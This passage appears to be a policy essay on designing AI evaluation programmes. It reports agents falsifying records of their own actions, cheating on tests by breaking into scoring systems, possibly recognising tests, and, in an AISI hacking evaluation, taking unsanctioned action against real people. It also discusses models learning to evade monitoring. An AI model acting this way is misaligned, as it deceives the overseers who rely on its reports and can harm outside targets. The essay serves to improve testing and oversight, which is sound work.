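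Agents had falsified some of the recorded output of their own actions in at least 96 (about 7%) of the transcripts METR reviewed after the Hugging Face attack. The cases METR found were small and obvious experiments, but a programme should keep a record that the agent cannot access. It should also avoid relying on a reviewing model from the same family as the model under test. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

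Better tests would prevent some cheating. CAISI has rewritten its rules to specify what a model may look up, and now runs its coding tests offline. Testers should remove tasks that are accidentally impossible, but a few deliberately impossible ones would be worth keeping inside a well-secured system, because they give a clean estimate of how often a model cheats.

When a model cheats, the programme should publish the result under each reasonable scoring rule, as METR did, along with the share of runs affected. Readers can then choose the figure that fits their question. Someone who wants to hire a coding agent should care most about the tasks it completed honestly. Someone worried about cyberattacks should be less quick to discard the runs that involved cheating, because a model that breaks into the scoring system has shown that it can break into a computer system, even though it failed the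 task.

Incidents during deployment provide a check on test results. If a model behaves well in tests but causes trouble in use, a likely explanation is that it recognised the tests, although different tools and permissions could also explain the difference. The comparison requires the number of runs, which often only the developer knows, because ten incidents in a thousand runs mean something very different from ten in a billion.

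AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that agents in one of its hacking evaluations took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in July 2026. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters. Willison (2026) quotes its technical paper, which reports 19 instances across 122 attempts at two tasks. The actions failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm. Because the testing conditions were deliberately permissive, these numbers are weak evidence of how often customers would see such behaviour. The incident does show that a model can act against real targets while its testers believe they are running an exercise.

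The hardest case to assess is a model that shows no misbehaviour in tests or in use. METR took some comfort from Sol's misbehaviour because it was so visible that OpenAI's monitoring would probably have caught something worse. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Less misbehaviour could still be reassuring, because an assessor who knows how the improvement came about can test this explanation. If a developer trained a model by penalising suspicious thoughts in its written reasoning, their absence is little evidence that the model behaves well. OpenAI says it doesn't do this, which makes its models' reasoning more informative, and an assessor with access to the training records could check that claim.

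Some test results cannot be interpreted. A programme should decide in advance when it will say so, because everyone involved will favour one interpretation once the figures arrive. One workable rule is to require safeguards unless a test shows that the model is below a capability threshold. For example, a developer might have to add safeguards once a model's time horizon reaches 50 hours. Sol is well below that threshold if cheating counts as failure, but above it if cheating attempts are excluded. The programme would then report that the test had not shown Sol to be below the threshold, and the developer would have to keep safeguards in place until a better test settled the matter. This would also give the developer a reason to help fix the test, which it would not have if an uninterpretable result counted as a pass.
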